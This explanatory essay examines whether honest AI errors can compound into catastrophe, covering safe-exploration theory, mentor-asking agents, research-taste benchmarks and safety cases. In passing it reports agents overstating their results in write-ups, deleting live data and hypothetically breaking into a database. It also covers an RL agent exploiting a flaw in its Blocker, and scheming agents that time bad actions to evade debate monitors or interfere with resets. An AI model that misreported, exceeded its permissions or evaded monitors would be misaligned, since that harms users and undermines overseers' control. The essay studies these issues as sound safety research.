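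One commenter objected that if a missing assessor was the main obstacle, AI companies would spend billions on building one, and there was no reason to think it would be harder than anything else they had built. Harth answered that this hadn't happened yet. Others doubted that the brain has much specialised machinery for checking thoughts. Harth agreed that this question was central to the disagreement, and said he could offer only the resemblance between language models and people who aren't paying attention as evidence.

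Another commenter extended the recent trend, in which the length of task that AI could complete doubled every four to six months. If that continued, AI would go from half an hour to 64 hours of mathematical work in about three and a half years. Harth did not expect doubling at any fixed interval. He thought that models might instead learn to do one more reasoning step reliably every so many months. One commenter supported him, arguing that models could use concepts such as multiplication only because people had already developed them, and could not develop concepts that build on one another from scratch.

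His critics have been right so far about tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks have been doubling about every 3.6 months, from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. That rate is faster than even the commenter's more optimistic figure. AI has also begun to solve very difficult open problems in mathematics.

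It is not yet known whether his date for general intelligence is right, and he had warned that almost all benchmarks test reasoning that is easy to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

Harth also thought that the lack of an assessor would delay the danger from AI, because an AI that schemes against people would need long chains of reasoning. The minefield argument suggests the opposite for accidents, because a strong generator with a weak judge can produce effective actions without identifying which ones are safe. According to another comment in the thread, someone who thinks about a problem for a month makes many mistakes, but these hardly affect the result if they can correct them. This is true of thinking, where a wrong step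 only wastes time, but not of actions that nobody can undo.

### How good is AI judgement?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers divided the scoring, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident in the scores and preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five.

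Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each result could be off by around 10 percentage points, so it's unclear whether any model other than Fable 5 did better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

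The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Such biases are more dangerous in a large search than random errors, because best-of-N selection will favour candidates that benefit from them. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

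The study compared the models' judgments with the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. The researchers' initial opinions were not reliable either, since before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

Models look much better in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well they choose and interpret experiments. In eight AI research tasks, the model decided what to try, a separate programming agent ran the experiment, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did better than the best human attempts. Sherburn estimates that it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37.

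The two tests are compatible. In TasteVal, a bad experiment uses some computing time and teaches the model something, while in *TASTE* the model has to judge an idea without trying it. A judge that must stop a disastrous action is in the same position as the model in *TASTE*, because it can't let the action be tried to see what happens.

Other results suggest that models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth researching. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of human work but fell far behind on concrete approaches.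 The test scores proposals by their resemblance to human research, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

None of these studies tests whether a model can recognise a disastrous action. A model could have poor taste in research and still recognise that it should not delete a hospital's records. The key figure in the worked example is the 10% of harmful candidates that get past the judge, and a test of research taste cannot measure that rate for any real system.

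The studies do show that models can misjudge their own results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures partly to the agents' poor judgement of what was good enough to publish and their difficulty abandoning approaches that weren't working.

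Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar test at Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which Epoch AI could see because it had measured the improvement itself. Someone who relied on the write-ups would have been a much worse judge, and a person supervising hundreds of agents may have time to read little else.

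## Can a system learn by trial and error without making the fatal error?

*Reinforcement learning* is the main form of machine learning by trial and error. A system, usually called the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many rounds it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The networks that learned Atari games worked this way, with the game score as the reward.

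At every step the agent can either take the action that has worked best so far or *explore*, which means trying something else in case it is better. An agent that never explores may stay with a mediocre option forever. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action occasionally, perhaps one time in twenty. But a random choice is as likely to pick an action that would wreck the machine as one that is merely unpromising.

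Engineers can sometimes prevent fatal errors by building in safeguards by hand. For example, a robot helicopter's software can take over from the learning agent and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Higher up, the agent can try odd manoeuvres because it has time to recover from a bad one. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all, but nobody could list every way an agent running a power grid might fail. Researchers working on *safe exploration* look for ways an agent can learn about such dangers without first experiencing them.

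### Why the usual guarantees assume a way back

Theorists often judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward the best strategy would have collected. For a good algorithm, they can prove that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The agent may make serious mistakes early on, as long as it makes up for them later.

This fails if the world contains a *trap*, a situation that no later action can undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an agent with two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 every time, and the second sends the agent to a state where neither button ever gives a reward again. An agent that knew this would always press the first button. But in another possible world the buttons are swapped, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first press. Whatever rule it follows,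 it will do badly in at least one of them.

Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that someone resets the agent after each episode, as in a video game. Some evaluate the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap where no action brings any reward is doing perfectly, because no other action would be better. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

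Researchers in this field often use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including the crash of a single car. Most such events would be accidents in the sense used here. Below, a *fatal error* is one that the agent cannot recover from, however much it harms anyone else.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a sufficiently difficult world, every *asymptotically optimal* agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. This requirement seems modest, since even an agent in a trap can meet it.

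Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times, gained nothing, and decided never to press it again. There is a possible world, identical to the real one so far, in which the 51st press brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, because they differ only after a press that it never makes. In the second world, it would miss that reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies after every later press, so the agent has to keep returning to the button forever. The argument also applies to any fixed plan of action, in any kind of situation that keeps coming up.

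Now suppose that each use of one of these plans has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent. The agent will carry out the plan without limit, and its chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N, which falls to zero as N grows. This is the minefield formula with a fixed p. The agent escapes only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have some way of destroying itself. The theorem also covers harm to others. Any event that the agent has a real chance of causing will eventually happen, unless it passes out of the agent's reach.

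The proof assumes that the real world does not offer nearly the highest possible reward forever, since an agent that had found this could stop exploring. That assumption is easy to accept, but it is hard to see why anyone would build an agent that had to become optimal in every possible world. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal child would have had to jump to find out.

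An agent that weighs probabilities can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second lever will never give a reward and a 25% belief that it does so from the start. It also values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait.

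Trying the second lever once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for always using the first, so some early exploration is worthwhile. But if the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries that lever again. It may miss a large reward, but it no longer has to try everything. The theorem is therefore little cause for concern about an agent that is willing to leave some actions untried.

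### Too many new situations and too few questions

An agent can also learn by asking somebody who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes a long series of decisions and can ask a mentor to show it what they would do. The agent never finds out how risky its own actions were. This is realistic, because a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely has not learned the probability of a crash. The agent should end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions.

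In general, a system can't learn by trial and error and be sure of avoiding a fatal error. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of decisions on which it asks a mentor for help falls towards zero, there are worlds in which a fatal error becomes practically certain as the decisions add up, even though the mentor would never make one.

They proved it by constructing such a world, in which all possible situations lie along a line cut into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and which one is safe varies from section to section without any pattern. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions, spread evenly along the line, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. If each risky action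 has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of being fatal, the agent can expect more than 11 fatal errors, and its chance of avoiding them all is about one in 77,000.

The proof works only if the number of sections is right. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one, so narrower sections allow only smaller risks. With a million sections, the average risk would be one in four million, and an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions, but many fewer than decisions.

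This result is closer to the minefield argument than the result about trying everything is, because this agent does not set out to explore. It fails because it keeps meeting new kinds of situation and does not ask about enough of them. But the proof only works if the dangers follow no pattern, so that knowing what is safe in 1,000 sections does not help predict what is safe in the other 9,000. Real dangers usually have something in common, so somebody who has learned not to delete one company's customer records does not have to learn it again for the next company.

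### When asking for help is enough

Plaut and colleagues showed that the agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour does follow a pattern, provided standard methods could learn that pattern in a world where mistakes do no lasting harm. The set of strategies the mentor might be using must have a finite *Littlestone dimension* or *VC dimension*, which measure how many different patterns the set can fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also arrive with some randomness, so that nobody can choose each one precisely to fool the agent. Under these conditions, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions it asks the mentor about tend to zero.

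The algorithm keeps a list of strategies that the mentor might be using and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. It usually follows a strategy drawn from this list, but occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. Before taking an action, it checks how similar the current situation is to earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action. If none is similar enough, it asks the mentor.

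The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each one small, because an action that the mentor took in almost the same situation cannot be very dangerous. The total risk over the whole run therefore stays very small, as long-term survival requires.

Kosoy proved a related guarantee in 2019 for an agent that can hand a move to an advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of which is true. It picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and works out the best action if that hypothesis is right. If the advisor would never take that action under some other plausible hypothesis, the agent lets the advisor move instead and uses what happens to update its beliefs. In the example with two buttons, the agent would hand over the first move, see which button the advisor pressed, and know which world it was in.

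Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, but otherwise it needs only some small chance of taking the best action, so the agent can end up doing better than its advisor. The number of moves the agent hands over to the advisor grows roughly as the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so planning 16 times as far ahead only about doubles that number. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions.

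Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which asks a mentor for help when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its moves and collected more reward than the mentor. It also beat three algorithms that explored on their own and fell into traps. The researchers guarantee only that Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still walk into a trap while doing what it believed was best, if it had drawn the wrong lesson from experience.

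*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that have to earn a high reward as well as stay safe. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices, so an agent scores very badly if it falls into a trap that the mentor avoids. The guarantee holds even if the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice, and even if an action can permanently change which situations the agent will meet.

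They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When it takes many numbers to describe a situation, the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help falls very slowly. With ten numbers, the agent would need about four million times as many decisions to halve the guaranteed limit on that share. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, because an agent that mistakes a new danger for something familiar will not ask for help. Reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

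### Bombs and blocked moves

Two sets of experiments from before language-model agents, both using games, show what outside knowledge can do. In Pommerman, four players place bombs to clear obstacles and eliminate each other. A bomb explodes after ten steps and can kill the player who placed it. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that on a typical starting board, a player who places a bomb and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of being caught in the explosion. It is not unusual to need eight bombs, and the chance of such a player surviving all eight is less than 2%.

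In the paper's worst case, the player places a bomb at the end of a narrow corridor. The player then has five possible actions at each of the next nine steps, which makes 5⁹, or 1,953,125, possible paths. Only one is safe, so a player moving at random would survive about once in two million tries.

The researchers then trained a neural network against opponents that never moved. It played 400,000 games and never won. They also trained a network with an added program that encoded the game's rules. Before each move, this program compared the time left before an explosion with the time needed to reach safety, and removed moves that were certain to be fatal. This network learned to win, and later won around 40% of its games against three copies of the game's standard computer player, where a player of equal strength would have won about 25%.

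Even a weak planner can help a system learn. In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) used a planning program that simulated a small number of games before each move. They ran 24 copies of a learning system in parallel on a smaller Pommerman board with two players, and let the planner choose the moves for one copy. The system learned faster and reached better strategies than it did without the planner. Doubling the number of simulated games to 150 per move brought no further improvement, probably because the slower planner provided fewer examples. They also note that ordinary learners in Pommerman often settle on never placing a bomb. This is safe but leaves the player with almost no way to win, much like the incapacitated agent in the theorem.

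In the second set of experiments, the outside knowledge came from a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) chose one outcome in each of three Atari games that the agent had to avoid from the start: moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked forbidden moves. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

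Without oversight, the agents made more than 10,000 forbidden moves in each game. With it, they made none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers are more varied, oversight cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, which would still mean about 100 deaths in a million frames.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level and score more points. It learned to do this by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The agent found this flaw by trial and error, without any aim of deceiving the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training examples, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

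Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing the agent for forbidden moves without blocking them. The agent made far fewer of them, but never stopped completely. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability that it would make such a move fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%. It kept forgetting what it had learned and had to repeat the mistake to learn it again. When the researchers stopped the agent from learning and made it always take its preferred action, it no longer attempted forbidden moves. So continued learning can raise p.

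Human oversight took much longer when mistakes were rare. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 examples of forbidden moves. A beginner agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and the person needed 0.8 seconds to check each observation, so collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. If the agent had attempted such a move only once in 100,000 observations, collecting them would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated that oversight would take at least a year. It is therefore hard to train a system to recognize the rarest dangers by waiting for examples, even though those dangers may matter most.

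### Robots that nobody resets

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested how simulated robots perform as mistakes become harder to undo. In one task, a robot arm had to move an object around a table, and the researchers placed the targets closer and closer to the edge. For agents that learned without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Agents that learned with a reset after each episode never ended a test run this way.

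The researchers then added a shelf below the edge of the table, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table just as often, but no run ended with an object permanently out of reach. So the increase had come from irreversibility, not from the difficulty of working near the edge.

In another task, a simulated robot with no mentor to ask had to get past an area that pulled it in with more force than its motors could overcome. Under several methods designed for safety or for learning without resets, the robot was caught more often as the area grew. Under one method, which built its own model of the world and used it to plan, the robot eventually learned to cross the area fast enough to escape. But it had also been caught while exploring, so it learned to cross safely only through errors that would have been fatal outside a simulation.

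### Agents that start with knowledge

All of this research concerns agents that know very little at the start. The proof that an agent must try everything applies to an agent that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues assumed no prior knowledge, though they expected some initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, the knowledge needed to avoid traps already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

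Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from huge amounts of human writing. An agent built on such a model does not have to delete a customer database to learn that this is a bad idea, because people have often written about the consequences. It does not explore at random either, as the log-in repair showed. The figure of one safe path in two million is therefore very weak evidence of how often such an agent will go wrong. An agent at work also normally stops when it has finished the job, so it does not have to try every possible action in case one is better.

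General knowledge helps less with facts that nobody has written down. Suppose a company has two databases with similar names, one for testing and one used by customers. A model may know that it should never delete a live database but not know which one is live. The model is then much like an agent in a section of the line where it has never asked a question. Someone at the company could tell it in a few seconds, but it will ask only if it notices that it does not know. None of these proofs or experiments shows how often today's agents notice.

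## Can a single blunder be catastrophic?

An agent that wipes out a company's records has caused an accident, not a catastrophe. The fourth premise of the minefield argument requires a single bad attempt to do very large harm that nobody can undo. A failed attempt has to meet four conditions to do that:

1. The system carries it out, and does not merely consider it.
2. It acts on the world outside a closed test environment.
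3. Nobody can undo it.
4. Its effects are very large.

A bad edit that an agent considers and rejects does not meet the first condition. The same edit made in a sandbox meets the first but not the second. If the agent makes it on a live website, it meets the first two but usually not the third, because the owner can reverse it. Agents have also deleted live data, which meets the first three conditions if there is no backup, but not the fourth.

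The chance per attempt, p, is the product of four probabilities, one for each condition. Suppose a system takes a harmful action in one attempt out of 100. One in ten of those actions affects the outside world, one in ten of those is irreversible, and one in a million of those does very large harm. Then p is one in ten billion. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a good sandbox is so valuable. If no action affects the outside world, p is zero whatever the other three probabilities are. The example also shows how much p depends on the last probability, which is the hardest to estimate.

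### Millions of attempts without a mine

In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large number of AI agents to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine.

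According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of agents that found the answer had about 10,000 members working at once. They could message each other, run code and read a saved copy of the internet. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that a fluid's motion stays smooth and others that it can break down. It encouraged them to try different approaches and later passed each group's most useful ideas to other groups. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that the motion of a fluid that starts at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

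The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If each message had carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the search would have had a 93% chance of causing one. The real chance was probably close to zero, because most of the attempts did not meet even the first of the four conditions, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any met the other three.

Most of the agents' attempts were ideas for steps in a proof. If an agent proposes a false step, at worst other agents waste time on it. The agents also ran code, which does meet the first condition, but OpenAI says that it kept them isolated and monitored them throughout. Reading a saved copy of a website does not change the website. If a program went wrong, OpenAI could stop it and start again, losing only some computing time. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*,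 a post about the announcement, that everything the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The main complaint about the search is that OpenAI treated two mathematicians working on related problems unfairly, which does not involve a mistake by an agent.

The second condition depends on the isolation, which could have had a flaw. With thousands of agents running code for days, one might find even a rare way out by chance. But an agent that got out by accident would still have to do something irreversible and very large to cause a catastrophe.

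### Why Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside

Most jobs give humans and AIs little opportunity to harm all of humanity by accident. This is roughly why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) leaves mistakes out of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. Severe harm here means incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity.

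They sort the dangers into four areas. In *misuse*, the user wants to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *Structural risks* come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. A *mistake* is a short series of outputs that causes harm without the system knowing that it would. In their example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut.

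Shah and colleagues expect the harm from mistakes to grow as AI systems act more in the real world. For example, hospital staff may pass on an important fact by word of mouth, and a system that sees only the digital records will miss it. But they think it fairly implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm. A system that might be attacked needs defences against someone who deliberately picks the most damaging action. An honest error is unlikely to be worse, so the same defences should stop it. Where errors are the main worry, as in industrial safety, engineers already have methods that have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues expect these methods to work about as well for AI, provided people keep using them. They admit that such harm is rare partly because an incident must do a lot of damage to count as severe.

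The comparison with attackers is convincing where the defence is a physical barrier or a limit on permissions. Software that refuses payments above a certain amount will do so whatever the reason for the request. The comparison is less convincing for other defences. Shah and colleagues themselves point out that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by threatening punishment, which does not prevent honest errors. An agent doing authorised work is also already past many of the barriers that keep outsiders away.

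The comparison with human mistakes leaves out the number of attempts. Suppose that safety engineering reduces the chance of severe harm to one in a trillion per action, and that people take a billion such actions a year. They would cause severe harm about once in a thousand years. If AI agents took a trillion such actions a year with the same safeguards, they would cause severe harm about once a year. So an excellent human record does not by itself show that the same safety methods will be good enough for AI.

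Some cases that fit the minefield argument are also not mistakes by this definition, because Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing about a harm if anything in the model or its training could in principle be used to predict it. A joke about death is a mistake if the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. But the hypothetical agent that broke into an airline's database to get a seat would probably count as misaligned, since a model's training data includes plenty about why people object to break-ins. Shah and colleagues do not offer the same reassurance about misalignment, which they consider much more dangerous.

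They suggest several ways to reduce mistakes further. Developers can make systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. They can also test a system in settings with gradually higher stakes, as they do with self-driving cars, or add a *shield*, which checks that each action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centres used one. Because a handful of honest errors could do severe harm in only a few settings, people could keep AI out of those settings.

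Shah and colleagues name two exceptions where severe harm from a mistake is more plausible. One is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push a country to deploy AI despite the risks. The other is research that develops a harmful technology without anyone realising how harmful it is.

### How many errors does a disaster need?

Very large harm usually takes many steps that fit together. Someone who wanted to ruin a large company from the inside might have to corrupt its accounts, destroy the backups and keep the staff from noticing. A system that makes errors at random is unlikely to make all the necessary errors in the necessary order. If a disaster needs ten particular wrong steps, and each error has a one-in-100 chance of being the step needed next, then ten errors in a row have a one-in-10²⁰ chance of producing the disaster.

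*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the number of errors part of a safety argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debates, in which one AI system defends an answer, another looks for weaknesses in it, and the winner receives a reward. The training is supposed to keep the agent's error rate below some limit, not to eliminate errors, so the safety case also has to show that the remaining errors are tolerable.

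Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that would lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as false research that the company then relies on. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and delivers a research paper. Further debates check the paper, and the operators reset the data centre. The agent is safe if it is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

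The fourth premise of the minefield argument means that Z is 1. The table shows how much this matters for an imaginary agent that takes 1,000 actions per run, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance of that many in one run | Chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | about one in 9 million | 0.01% |

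A Z of 5 looks safe for a single run but not for a thousand. A Z of 10 is safe for both, but only if the operators reset everything between runs. If the effects of bad actions carried over, the agent would accumulate ten of them after about ten runs. Buhl and colleagues warn about this, and add that an agent might interfere with the reset.

They also assume, very pessimistically, that every error does the worst possible damage and that all the errors serve one plan, because a scheming agent could save its bad actions for the places where the debates can't catch them. Honest mistakes are much less dangerous. If even a clever saboteur needs ten bad actions to cause a disaster, ten random ones will hardly ever cause it.

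The argument works only in what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a *low-stakes* setting. A setting is low-stakes if the damage a system could do before its developers next retrain it is small compared with everything that could be lost. We can estimate the maximum damage by multiplying the most that a single decision could do by the number of decisions the system makes in that time. An agent that can waste at most $1,000 per decision and makes 50 decisions before it is retrained can waste at most $50,000, which a large company can afford.

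Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be used in low-stakes settings, and they say their argument is not yet strong even for the research agent. One of their ideas for riskier settings is to apply the training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, so that the actions are judged before they can do harm.

### Discoveries that nobody can take back

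A single error may be enough to cause a catastrophe if other people or natural processes complete the remaining steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without getting a black one, but it cannot undo an invention once it is made.

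This is close to a minefield. Each new line of research is a draw, nobody can be sure of a ball's colour beforehand, and AI that speeds up research lets us draw faster. It is also the first of the two exceptions that Shah and colleagues make. They imagine an AI system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, Kurt Vonnegut's fictional substance that freezes any water it touches. The system has not failed at its task, and testing whether the compound does what the researchers wanted would not reveal the danger.

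A sealed data centre does not solve this problem, because the purpose of the research is to bring the result out. The Navier–Stokes search was harmless partly because its product was a proof about fluids. Lean checked whether the proof was correct, but not whether it was safe to publish. The safety of publishing a result rarely matters in mathematics, but it matters a great deal in some other sciences.

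However, a design on a screen does not meet the first condition. Someone still has to decide to make it, which gives people time to think about what it would do. Scientists warned of the danger of *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, before anyone had made one. Shah and colleagues suggest that, without this warning, an AI system might have developed mirror life without understanding the risk. The case suggests that very dangerous inventions may exist, and shows that people can sometimes recognise one before making it.

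A discovery is hard to take back even if the discoverer keeps the details secret, because the news that something is possible encourages others to look for it. OpenAI began its search after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Willison reports a similar remark about security by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, that a rumour of a flaw in a program is now enough for people to find a way to exploit it, because they can set agents to work on it.

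Most of Bostrom's examples of black balls involve people who choose to use a destructive technology, so the danger is largely misuse. The minefield argument needs a discovery that causes a catastrophe by accident while people are working with it in good faith. Nobody knows whether such discoveries exist. They are still the most plausible way for a single honest attempt to cause a catastrophe, because the harm can spread on its own once it starts.

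### Small faults that spread

In some systems the parts depend on each other so closely that one fault causes many more. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a small trading error that sets off a chain of automatic responses in a financial market, and a power station whose failure spreads through the grid. When one part of a network fails, the others may have to carry its load, and some of them may then fail too. Similarly, if one AI system produces a wrong figure and others build on it, the error can grow at each stage, or travel in a loop and come back larger.

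In such a network, the size of the harm depends more on the connections than on the original fault. The agent in the power grid example burns out one line, which could leave one town without power for an hour or cause a national blackout, depending on the state of the rest of the grid. An engineer who examined only the agent's permissions could therefore underestimate the damage it might do.

This makes it easier to meet the fourth condition but not the third. Engineers can restart a grid after a blackout, and share prices recovered after the Flash Crash of 2010. Designers also add devices that cut off a failing part before the fault spreads. A cascade would have to do lasting damage on a huge scale to count as a catastrophe, and ordinary networks rarely seem capable of that.

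Nuclear weapons are different because their effects are irreversible and very large by design. A fault as small as a false alarm could lead to an attack within minutes, because armed forces stand ready to respond that quickly. Hellman counted thousands of low-level false alerts, which did not lead to war because people judged them false in time. Competition puts pressure on countries to drop this safeguard, since a country that waits for human approval may fear losing to one that does not. Shah and colleagues note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If they keep to this, an AI system's error could still mislead the people in charge, but it could not launch a weapon by itself.

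### Harm that builds up

A catastrophe may not need a single large blunder. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could destroy civilisation or damage it beyond recovery. In the *decisive* version, this happens in one sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In the *accumulative* version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses under a moderate shock that it would once have survived. She compares this with climate change, where individually insignificant emissions add up to a significant total.

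Her main illustration is set in 2040. False content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with.

The danger depends mainly on whether society can repair damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose the world's agents cause 100 serious accidents a day and people can clean up 120, so the backlog stays small. If the number of agents grows by half, there will be 150 accidents a day, and after a year almost 11,000 will be waiting to be cleaned up, even though accidents are no worse and no more likely per attempt. The number of attempts therefore matters in a way that it does not in the minefield formula, where the outcome depends on whether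 one particular attempt is fatal.

Accumulation therefore replaces the fourth premise rather than supporting it. It also makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy, because a slow decline gives people years of warning. They may still fail to act, since each harm looks too small to justify a drastic response, but they could add repair capacity or reduce the number of agents at any point. Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario is also deliberate, such as government spying and criminal attacks, so failed attempts by honest agents would be only one contribution among many.

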